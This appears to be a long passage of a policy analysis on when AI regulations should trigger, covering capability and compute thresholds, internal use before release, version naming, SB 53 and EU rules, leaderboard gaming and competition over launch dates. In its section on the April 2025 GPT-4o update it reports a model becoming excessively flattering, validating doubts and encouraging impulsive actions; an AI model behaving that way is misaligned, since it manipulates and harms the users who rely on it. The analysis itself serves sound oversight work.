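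| 67.4 a year, the higher estimate | 5.5 | 7.8 | 34 |

The last row is a stress case rather than a forecast, since it depends so heavily on one model. But it gives a sense of what a six-month gap could miss. On Anthropic's index, 34 points is roughly the difference between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, a gain that took almost two years.

Regulators can also use the formula to work out how often to check for a given margin. With an eight-point margin, they need to check every six months at the oldest rate, about every 14 weeks at the middle rate, and about every six weeks in the stress case.

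The time in the formula should include the check itself and any delay in putting safeguards in place. METR's review of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October. At 28.8 points a year, models would have gained about six points during those 11 weeks.

Measurement error also adds to the margin a rule needs. When Gemini 3 Pro led Epoch AI's table in late 2025 with a score of 154, its confidence interval ran from 151.5 to 158.4. That 6.9-point range is much wider than the 1.3-point margin that monthly checks would seem to require at the old rate. With a margin of only 1.3 points, a rule would often trigger, or fail to trigger, because of noise.

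The formula also assumes steady growth. If a new generation of model brings a five-point jump, monthly testing does not make that jump smaller. A developer has to test the new generation before anyone uses it, regardless of the testing schedule.

Anthropic's old policy partly addressed changes in pace by requiring new tests after each fourfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it triples in six months, which is within the policy's sixfold margin. At double that pace, it grows ninefold in six months and exceeds the margin, but the fourfold trigger would have required a test after less than four months. Tests tied to progress come sooner when progress is faster, though the margin is hard to measure.

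### What capability and compute thresholds miss

A model's crossing of a capability threshold goes undetected until someone tests for that ability. A general index can miss a jump in one field, so the growth rate and margin have to be estimated separately for each danger, and most dangers have too few test results to estimate either.

Another problem with thresholds defined by a rate of progress is that a change in the rate takes time to detect. After three months, growth of 15.7 points a year and growth of 28.8 points a year differ by only about 3.3 points, roughly half the width of Gemini 3 Pro's confidence interval. Several models have to appear before anyone can distinguish the two trends.

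Anthropic's threshold for automated research, a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI, seems to have had this problem. Early in November, the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's report suggested Anthropic had already crossed it. Four days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. In METR's data, the acceleration dates to October 2025, so if Cotra is right, the declaration was probably late, even though Anthropic based it on a forecast, which should have made it early.

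A compute threshold applies early enough to avoid these delays, but it can't detect a jump that comes from better methods. According to EconoTimes, METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic.

A compute rule might still have flagged Mythos Preview. Some outsiders think training it took around 10^27 operations, although Anthropic has not published a figure and its co-founder says outsiders tend to guess too high. Regulators could have learned from such a rule that a very large model was coming, but not that it would be eight points ahead of the last one or unusually good at hacking.

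### The weeks before release

A release trigger has no effect while a company uses a model only internally. Companies seldom publish how long internal use lasts, but Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. Employees had an early version from 24 February, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on the system card. Anthropic announced the model and gave it a limited release six weeks later. A rule triggered only by general release would not have applied until Fable 5 reached the public on 9 June, 15 weeks after employees started using Mythos Preview.

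At 28.8 points a year, a developer's best model improves by about three points in six weeks. The gap between a company's best model and the best one outsiders can examine is often larger, because a new generation starts with a jump in capability. In February and March, Anthropic's employees were using an early version of a model that would score about eight points above the best one on sale.

More recent figures give an indirect estimate of how far internal models are ahead of released ones. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, or about 12 weeks of progress at 28.8 points a year. OpenAI's internal model had a loss 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra, or about ten weeks of progress at the recent rate. These figures measure leads in capability, not how long anyone used the models, and the companies may never release either one. But the two estimates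 are similar, which suggests that an outsider who tests only released models is commonly two or three months behind.

Disclosure duties provide limited coverage of this period. The main one in American law is California's requirement for quarterly summaries of internal risk. If a developer starts using a model internally at a random point in the quarter and announces it six weeks later, there is a 46% chance that a summary is due before the announcement.

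A shorter reporting interval would help, but a duty to notify a regulator when internal use begins would help more. For Mythos Preview, the duty would have applied on 24 February, and the regulator could have asked for test results before most of the six weeks had passed. The duty would need a clear definition of internal use that covers employees doing real work with a model but not an engineer checking whether a half-trained version runs.

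### Dangers that nobody listed

The best argument for release triggers is that a fixed list of tests cannot cover a danger nobody has thought of. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of pretraining loss. The lists can also omit known dangers. The test in the US order covers only hacking, and Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking when Mythos Preview arrived.

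After a model launches, many people try things with it that its developer did not. In June, Amazon's researchers reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its release, despite long testing beforehand. Officials could act on that report without having predicted the weakness. If only a list of capability tests could trigger a response, they would have had to wait for someone to add a new test.

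The June case only moderately supports this argument, because Anthropic's evidence suggests that the finding was not very dangerous. The GLM 5.3 experiment is a better example of outsiders finding a serious ability after release. It also shows the main limitation of responding at that point, since nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are already public. But the developer of a hosted model can switch it off or change its safeguards within hours, so a power to respond after launch is worth having for hosted models, even those that have passed every test. That power does not protect against harm that a model causes inside the company before launch, such as sabotage or a breach of someone else's systems.

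## Version names, updates and marketing

Several duties begin when a developer releases a "new" model, but developers decide which releases get a new name. A rule that relied on names would not have covered the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024 under the same name as the June version. The upgrade scored 49% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, up from 33.4%, and users began calling it 3.6 to tell the two apart.

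### What counts as one model

People use "model" for at least five different things.

| Meaning | What it refers to | How it can mislead a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The numbers that training produces | Two products can share weights but differ in safeguards, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do |
| Fine-tuned version | The weights after further training, often for a narrower task | A little extra training can remove safeguards |
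| Dated snapshot | A version that the developer freezes and labels with a date | Customers who ask for the general name may get a newer snapshot without noticing |
| System | The weights together with instructions, tools and filters | New tools can add abilities while the weights stay the same |
| Product name | What customers see | The company can put different weights behind it at any time |

A user who selects a model by name may get answers from a different one. According to *Cyber Safety*, an OpenAI page for software developers, when the company's monitors detect suspicious hacking activity in GPT-5.3-Codex, they send the riskiest requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. The safeguard is sensible, but an outsider testing GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking skills may partly be measuring GPT-5.2 and so underestimate the newer model.

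One model can also have several names. In the figures Kaplan published, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same pretraining loss, which suggests that Anthropic built all three on one pretrained model. If so, the European Commission would treat them as one model, even though their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose by more than ten points.

Version numbers are not much help either. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 about six weeks after GPT-4.5, so the numbers don't always go up. A small increase in the number can also come with an important change in capability. In its safety document for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI judged the model very capable at hacking but below its High threshold for that capability. GPT-5.3-Codex, released 11 weeks later, was the first model OpenAI treated as High for hacking.

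### Legal tests for a new or modified model

California's SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model and each "substantially modified version" of an old one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but a large developer must explain in its own published framework how it decides which changes count, according to the text in the AI law database AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Smaller frontier developers must also report on modified models but don't have to publish a framework, so for them the phrase has no definition.

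OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with SB 53, does not seem to include such a test. The closest passage, which covers only models subject to the EU AI Act, describes when OpenAI updates a model report, for example after further training has materially changed a model's capabilities. Anthropic supports updating safety documents when developers have "substantially modified" a model, so the companies seem to accept the principle. But without a published test, the attorney general would struggle to show that a developer had applied it wrongly.

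The EU's rule that further development never creates a new model applies only to the original developer, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025), its comparison of the draft and final guidelines.

Another company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change. Its *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below this threshold.

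Suppose a developer trained a model with 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which puts it in the EU's systemic-risk class. A third of that is 8 × 10^24. If the company modifying the model doesn't know and can't estimate the original figure, the guidelines use a third of the 10^25 threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24.

| Who modifies the model | Compute used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Another company that knows the original figure | 5 × 10^24 | Below 8 × 10^24, so it does not become a provider |
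| Another company that knows the original figure | 9 × 10^24 | It becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission |
| Another company that cannot know or estimate the figure | 5 × 10^24 | Above 3.3 × 10^24, so it becomes a provider |
| The original developer | 9 × 10^24 | Still the same model, whose documents the developer must keep up to date |

The first and third companies do the same work, but only the third becomes a provider. An original developer can therefore affect its customers' duties by publishing or withholding its compute figure.

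At the rental price used earlier, 8 × 10^24 operations would cost about $11 million, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. Fine-tuning a model to comply with dangerous requests can take a tiny fraction of that compute, so the test is poor at catching the modifications that would worry a regulator most. The Commission calls the test only indicative, which leaves some room to treat a dangerous modification as significant even if it used little compute.

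The EU approach to a developer's own updates is stronger than California's. In the EU, the developer of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing that risk for as long as the model is in use, whatever the company calls each version. In California, an update prompts a new report only if the developer decides that the change was substantial.

### "Experimental" and "not a frontier model"

Disputes over two releases in spring 2025 showed how much can depend on a company's description of its product. The disputes were about voluntary promises, because neither California's law nor the EU duties applied yet.

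Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report safety tests. It told TechCrunch that it had tested the model but considered the release "experimental", and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. When Google said this, anyone could already use the model for free in the Gemini app. Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a more detailed one on 28 April.

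In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the safety commitments it had made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. The commitments had no legal force, so Google faced no penalty.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025, also without a safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate report. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the model offered no new ways of interacting with it and was no more intelligent than o3. OpenAI put some of GPT-4.1's test results on a new web page but did not publish a full report.

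OpenAI's argument had some merit because o3 came out with a full safety report two days after GPT-4.1. Google's was weaker because a free app with very many users exposes people to much the same risks whether or not its maker calls it experimental.

Google's argument would now be fairly weak under SB 53, because Google would have difficulty claiming that a consumer app falls under the law's exception for development and evaluation. OpenAI's argument might still succeed in a different form, because GPT-4.1 would not be a frontier model under the act if it took no more than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders have no published figure to check this against.

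### An update without a new name

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The product kept its name, and OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Users soon noticed that the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

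OpenAI published two explanations, on 29 April and 2 May. It had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to launch. It has since promised to announce even small updates and to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

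None of the triggers in current law would clearly have caught this update before its release. It used little compute relative to the original training and gave the model no new dangerous ability. A rule requiring a safety report for every update would have applied, but reports under SB 53 cover catastrophic risk, so they might have left out the flattery. The problem became known because a great many people used the model and complained. The case supports a duty to monitor models after release and to keep the previous version ready, as OpenAI did.

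### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In its safety document, OpenAI said it was treating the model as High for cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, saying it was the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

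Within days, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had breached SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards against deception and sabotage in its own framework.

OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company conceded the framework was "ambiguous" on this point and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety document. OpenAI judged from indirect tests and its own experts' views that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

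The critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before releasing the newer one. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

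The critics have the stronger argument on timing, because a company that can explain what its framework means in the same document that announces a release can adjust the rule to fit the product. It is much less clear whether OpenAI broke the law. Its reading of the framework was at least possible, and SB 53 excuses some misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action appears to have followed.

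OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework would make a similar complaint harder to bring. It commits the company to "appropriate" safeguards and does not repeat the disputed list of safeguards for models that are good at hacking. That list remains in the Preparedness Framework.

### When companies advertise danger

A company may avoid a duty by calling a model a minor update, or gain attention, customers or influence over policy by calling it dangerous. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model. In principle this covers exaggerating the risk as well as downplaying it, although a company that sincerely overestimated the risk would have a good defence.

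People have argued about such claims since GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a model with 1.5 billion parameters but released only a much smaller version, citing concerns about malicious uses such as fake news and spam. It called the decision an experiment in responsible release. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November.

By then there was some evidence about the danger. OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of text from the full model at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-size version that was already public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. Two graduate students had already published a replication of the full model in August, using about $50,000 of computing.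 In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reproduced a model of that size for $672.

OpenAI probably overestimated the danger of GPT-2 itself. Its concern about machine-written propaganda was sensible but a few model generations early. The delay did little harm, and it gave researchers nine months to study the smaller versions. It also brought OpenAI a great deal of publicity, and observers could not tell how much of the decision was due to caution and how much to a desire for attention. The absence of known misuse is weak evidence that the model was harmless, since a successful fake would go unnoticed.

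Outsiders could test more of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview in 2026. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. It could not describe most of them publicly because they had not yet been fixed. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases, which is useful but not fully independent evidence.

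Four outside checks covered different parts of the claim:

- Britain's AI Security Institute ran the model through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.
- Mozilla used the model on Firefox and repaired 271 vulnerabilities that it had found, in a single release of the browser. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22.
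- The security company AISLE gave small, cheap models the code containing some of Anthropic's showcase flaws. All eight models it tried detected the main one, in the operating system FreeBSD. But AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, which is much of the work, and it sells a competing product.
- Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, received a Mythos report listing five confirmed vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity, and he concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing.

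Together these results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was very good at hacking. Stenberg's result fits this claim because curl is unusually well tested and had few serious flaws left to find. The evidence that the model was uniquely dangerous is weaker. Within weeks, the AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI had put that model on general release with much less publicity. A government that judged the two models by their announcements would have seen a bigger difference between them than the tests suggest.

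OpenAI's announcements about Astra mixed claims that outsiders could check with ones they could not. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* reports that OpenAI first publicised the model's solutions to ten long-standing mathematical problems, which had cost about $2,000 each. OpenAI published the proofs, so any mathematician could examine them. The warning about hacking came soon afterwards and rested on OpenAI's own tests. A regulator can't treat the model's success in mathematics as confirmation of its hacking capabilities.

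### Leaderboards as triggers

China's draft export controls would use a global top-ten ranking as one of their tests, but companies have some control over their rankings. The best-known leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, shows users two anonymous answers to the same question, asks them to vote for the better one, and calculates each model's score from the votes.

In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, ranked second on the leaderboard. People could not download that version, and the public one ranked 32nd when the site tested it. The site's operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their own policy. Meta said that it regularly experimented with custom versions. A rule covering the top ten models would have applied to Llama 4 Maverick if the regulator went by the experimental version's rank, but not if it went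 by the public version's.

That month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem was wider. They found that a few large developers could test many versions privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta had tested 27 private versions before the Llama 4 launch. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all voting data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In an experiment with a smaller model, training on more of the site's data roughly doubled the model's win rate on a related test.

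Choosing the best of many versions raises a score even if none of them is really better. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions and each score has a random error of about 10 points. On average, the highest of 27 such scores will be about two standard errors above the true value, which is 20 points too high. Under the scoring formula

chance of winning a vote = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

a lead of d = 20 points means winning about 53% of votes. This is a tiny difference in quality, but where many models have similar scores it can move one several places. Singh and colleagues saw the effect of noise directly when they submitted two identical copies of a model and the scores came out 17 points apart.

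The site's operators replied that any developer could use private testing and disputed some of the paper's calculations. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The selection effect is statistical, however, and does not depend on anyone's motives. Collecting new votes after a model's release would remove most of the part of its advantage that is due to chance, but not the part that comes from training on the site's data.

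If a high leaderboard rank brought legal duties, companies would have an incentive to avoid one, and could submit a weaker version or stay off the leaderboard. Users' votes are also a poor measure of dangerous skills. A regulator that wants to use rankings should at least name the leaderboard, require companies to submit the same weights that customers get, and count only votes cast after release.

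### Words and checkable facts

| Trigger | Where it depends on the company's words | What someone else can check |
|---|---|---|
| A new name or version number | Entirely | Only when the name appeared |
| A "substantially modified" model | The developer sets the test, if it publishes one | Whether the developer followed that test |
| Release to third parties | Very little, if the law ignores labels such as "experimental" | Whether outsiders have access, and since when |
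| Training compute | The developer's own estimate | Training records and cloud bills, for a regulator that can demand them |
| A capability threshold | Heavily, if the company runs and interprets the tests | The result, given access to the same weights and tools |
| A place on a leaderboard | The company chooses which version to enter | The votes, and whether the entry matches the public model |

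Release to third parties is the easiest trigger for outsiders to check. Compute and capability triggers can also rest on facts, but only if someone other than the developer has access to those facts. The weakest triggers are version names, undefined phrases such as "substantially modified", and claims in an announcement.

A regulator could make updates easier to track by requiring a cryptographic hash of each set of weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. Comparing hashes would show whether two names referred to the same weights, or whether a developer had replaced the weights behind one name. Hashes would not show whether a change mattered or detect new tools or instructions, so the developer would also have to log those and repeat a fixed set of tests after each change.

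The EU is best placed to check what companies tell it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict access to them since 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). California has no comparable power to test models, but its Department of Technology must consider whether outsiders can verify the law's definitions when it recommends changes to them.

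Independent auditors could do some of this work elsewhere. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. It recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions change. It also recommends new reviews after major releases and automated monitoring in between. The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the methods for the top two levels do not exist yet.

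## Competition over release dates

A rule that delays a launch reduces the developer's sales and gives its rivals time to catch up. Developers can limit both effects by changing what they train, how they test it or when they release it, and release triggers and capability triggers encourage different changes.

### What each trigger rewards

A release trigger can reward a developer for launching before the rule applies. The EU AI Act's duties began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not issue fines during the first of those two years, which reduced the benefit of launching early. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off, which suggests that the extra time mattered little to the company.

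A release trigger also gives developers a reason to keep a model in-house. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies the company's risk process to models it has deployed externally, but to internal models only in some cases, and only to the risk that they get around oversight. A developer that holds back its best model can avoid much of this work and still use the model to build the next one. It gives up revenue, but this becomes easier to justify as models get better at AI research.

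A compute threshold gives developers a reason to stop just below it, mainly if they are already close. A company planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut it by about 5% and fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, about ten days of progress would make up for the lost compute. A company planning 2 × 10^26 would have to halve its run and would need almost five months of progress to compensate. No developer is publicly known to have stopped short for this reason. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26, but the company attributes this to efficient training and has asked for a lower threshold.

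A capability threshold gives a developer a reason not to find out what its model can do. A company that declares its model dangerous has to add safeguards, such as the monitoring that OpenAI introduced for Astra. With a compute overhead of 20%, the same chips do about 17% less other work. A rival with an equally capable model and weaker tests could avoid those safeguards, or postpone them by taking longer to interpret its results. Developers don't always act on this incentive. OpenAI and Anthropic have both added safeguards before they had definite evidence of a dangerous capability.

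### A two-company example

Suppose companies A and B are each about to launch a comparable model. The numbers here are illustrative. Being the only company selling such a model is worth $10 million a day, roughly a fifth of the daily revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year. After training ends, each company spends 40 days on its own tests and product work before it is ready to launch. A government review takes 30 days.

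| Rule | A is ready 20 days before B | A is ready 20 days after B |
|---|---|---|
| No review | A is first by 20 days, worth $200 million | B is first by 20 days, worth $200 million |
| Review of A only, starting when A is ready to launch | B is first by 10 days, worth $100 million | B is first by 50 days, worth $500 million |
| Review of both, starting when each is ready to launch | A is first by 20 days, worth $200 million | B is first by 20 days, worth $200 million |
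| Review of A only, starting when A's training ends | A is first by 20 days, worth $200 million | B is first by 20 days, worth $200 million |

If the government reviews only company A, the gap between the companies shifts by $300 million in company B's favour, whichever was ahead. If A was leading, it also loses first place. The US government did something close to this in June, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic alone.

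If a review applies to both companies, each loses 30 days of sales and customers wait longer, but the order of launches stays the same. The rule works only if neither company can evade it, since a company that skipped the review would gain 30 days on a rival that complied. With these numbers, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than the value of being first for two and a half hours. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, which equals the value of being first for 60 days.

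A review that starts at the end of training does not delay A's launch, because it finishes ten days before A's own preparations do. It also reduces the benefit of rushing. If A cuts its preparations from 40 days to 15, it launches 25 days sooner under a review that starts when the model is ready, but only ten days sooner under one that starts when training ends. Because that review takes 30 days, cutting preparations below 30 days does not make the launch any earlier.

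It is hard to define when training ends. Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so a company could declare it finished early to start the review period, and officials would then examine a version that customers never get. That is a good reason for US officials to prefer models that are close to release, but a review at that stage is more likely to delay the launch.

The US order schedules government access by counting back from the planned release to partners, so a company that submits its model early enough need not delay that release. If the company submits late, or officials take longer than it expected, it is in A's position in the second row of the table.

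### Shortened tests and neighbouring launches

GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a company rushing its tests to beat a rival's date. OpenAI launched it on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. In September 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's safety staff had nine days for testing because executives wanted to launch before the conference. People familiar with the work told the paper that a later analysis found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. An OpenAI spokesperson had told the *Washington Post* in July that the launch was stressful for the company's teams but that the company did not cut corners. The evidence for the motive comes from unnamed insiders, but it is much stronger than the timing alone.

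The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that some testers had only days, compared with six months for GPT-4. Its sources attributed the change to competition, while OpenAI attributed it to more efficient methods, including automated tests.

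Both explanations could be true. A company can repeat a known test much faster by automating it, but people still need time to look for abilities they did not expect. One tester told the *Financial Times* that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. A review lasting a few days could easily have missed them.

Launches close together are weaker evidence of competition. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Neither company could have built its model in response to the other's launch that day. Either could have moved its release date, but the dates alone do not show whether one did.

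Some rival launches will fall close together by chance. Suppose four companies each launch six notable models a year at random times. A given launch then has about a 14% chance of falling within a day of a rival's, so about three of the 24 launches would do so. The real number would be higher because companies mostly launch on weekdays. To show that competition caused a particular date, an investigator would need other evidence, such as internal messages or a schedule that changed after news of a rival's plans.

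### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to weaken its safeguards in response to a competitor's launch. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 announcement of the current version, explains that the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first meet four conditions:

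- It rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has changed.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The argument for the clause is that safeguards prevent little harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, but would still block some legitimate users, who might then move to the less careful company. This argument is reasonable when the two models have similar abilities and are equally easy to obtain. It is weaker if OpenAI's model is better at the dangerous task or the rival might soon repair its safeguards.

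Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it. The main objection is that it lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival launches a similar model that blocks 80%. OpenAI could drop to 81% and still be more protective than the rival, although it would let through 19 dangerous requests in every 100 instead of one. Another company with a similar clause could then cite both OpenAI and the rival as weak competitors.

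The third condition is the main protection against this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition. The conditions do not require the company to restore its safeguards if the rival improves. OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause publicly, and its rewrite of the framework may change the clause.

Anthropic's current policy makes some promises to delay depend on what its rivals do. In the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the policy's February rewrite argues that earlier versions already allowed for revision if other developers had no similar commitments, but accepts that Anthropic had given people the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

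Anthropic's two commitments to delay apply only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence that it is well ahead or that its competitors have strong safeguards. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either is true.

A third commitment works in the opposite direction from OpenAI's clause. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. Anthropic does not promise to delay a model in the meantime, so the commitment is useful but fairly weak.

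### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced delays at several stages of a model's life. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

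Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for blocking misuse were not good enough for those models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying this had delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring.

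As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more capable model can help build the next one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

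These steps go against the incentives described above, particularly the limit on internal use, which no customer would have noticed. They are also hard to check. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next six weeks on later training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim. METR and other outside evaluators may provide a better check, since according to Johnson they now have similar access to Anthropic's models as employees do.

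It is unclear whether the delays hurt Anthropic's standing with investors. Its shares rose about 7% after the announcement. But Nolan also reports rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so the rise does not show that investors rewarded caution.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that one company's good practices can spread through a "Race to the Top". He asks people who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to compete on capability as well as safety. Amodei's mechanism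 probably works for practices that are easy to copy. It is less likely to persuade a rival to accept a long delay, since the rival gains most by continuing while Anthropic waits.

### How much time the delays gain

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this estimate is probably slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, six weeks of research would let the company get the same result with about 19% less compute. It can also run experiments on the chips that pretraining would have used.

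The delay could still be valuable, because the estimate covers only how fast capabilities arrive. Six weeks of better security could prevent the theft of a model, and Anthropic may find problems easier to fix before training than afterwards.

Lifland expects a waiting period to have a larger effect, because it would apply to successive models and delay those that help with research.

| Measure | Event it postpones | AI Futures Project's estimate |
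|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Arrival of dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout a rapid acceleration | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| The same 60–90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
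| Cap of 15% on compute for capabilities research from January 2027 | A runaway acceleration in AI research | About a year |

All these figures come from one group's models, and the group favours the measure with the largest effect. Lifland stresses that the estimates for the 60–90 day wait are highly uncertain and generously assume that the wait covers every small improvement. The ranking is more believable than the precise figures, because a cap restricts research every day, while a delay to one training run does not affect most research.

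### Limiting research compute instead

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies shift chips away from making models more capable. In its example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%. Safety research and classifiers also get more compute. A 15% cap on capabilities research would go slightly further.

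A company would log every job on its chips, classify each as capabilities work or other work, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check the totals. Each report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as other work.

A cap removes much of the reward for rushing to a particular date, because it applies continuously and doesn't depend on names, launches or test scores. A company also can't avoid it by keeping a model internal. The larger share for customers would reduce the commercial cost, since companies could sell more of what they already have. But they would still compete to get the most from the compute they were allowed, and better research methods would make each chip-hour more productive.

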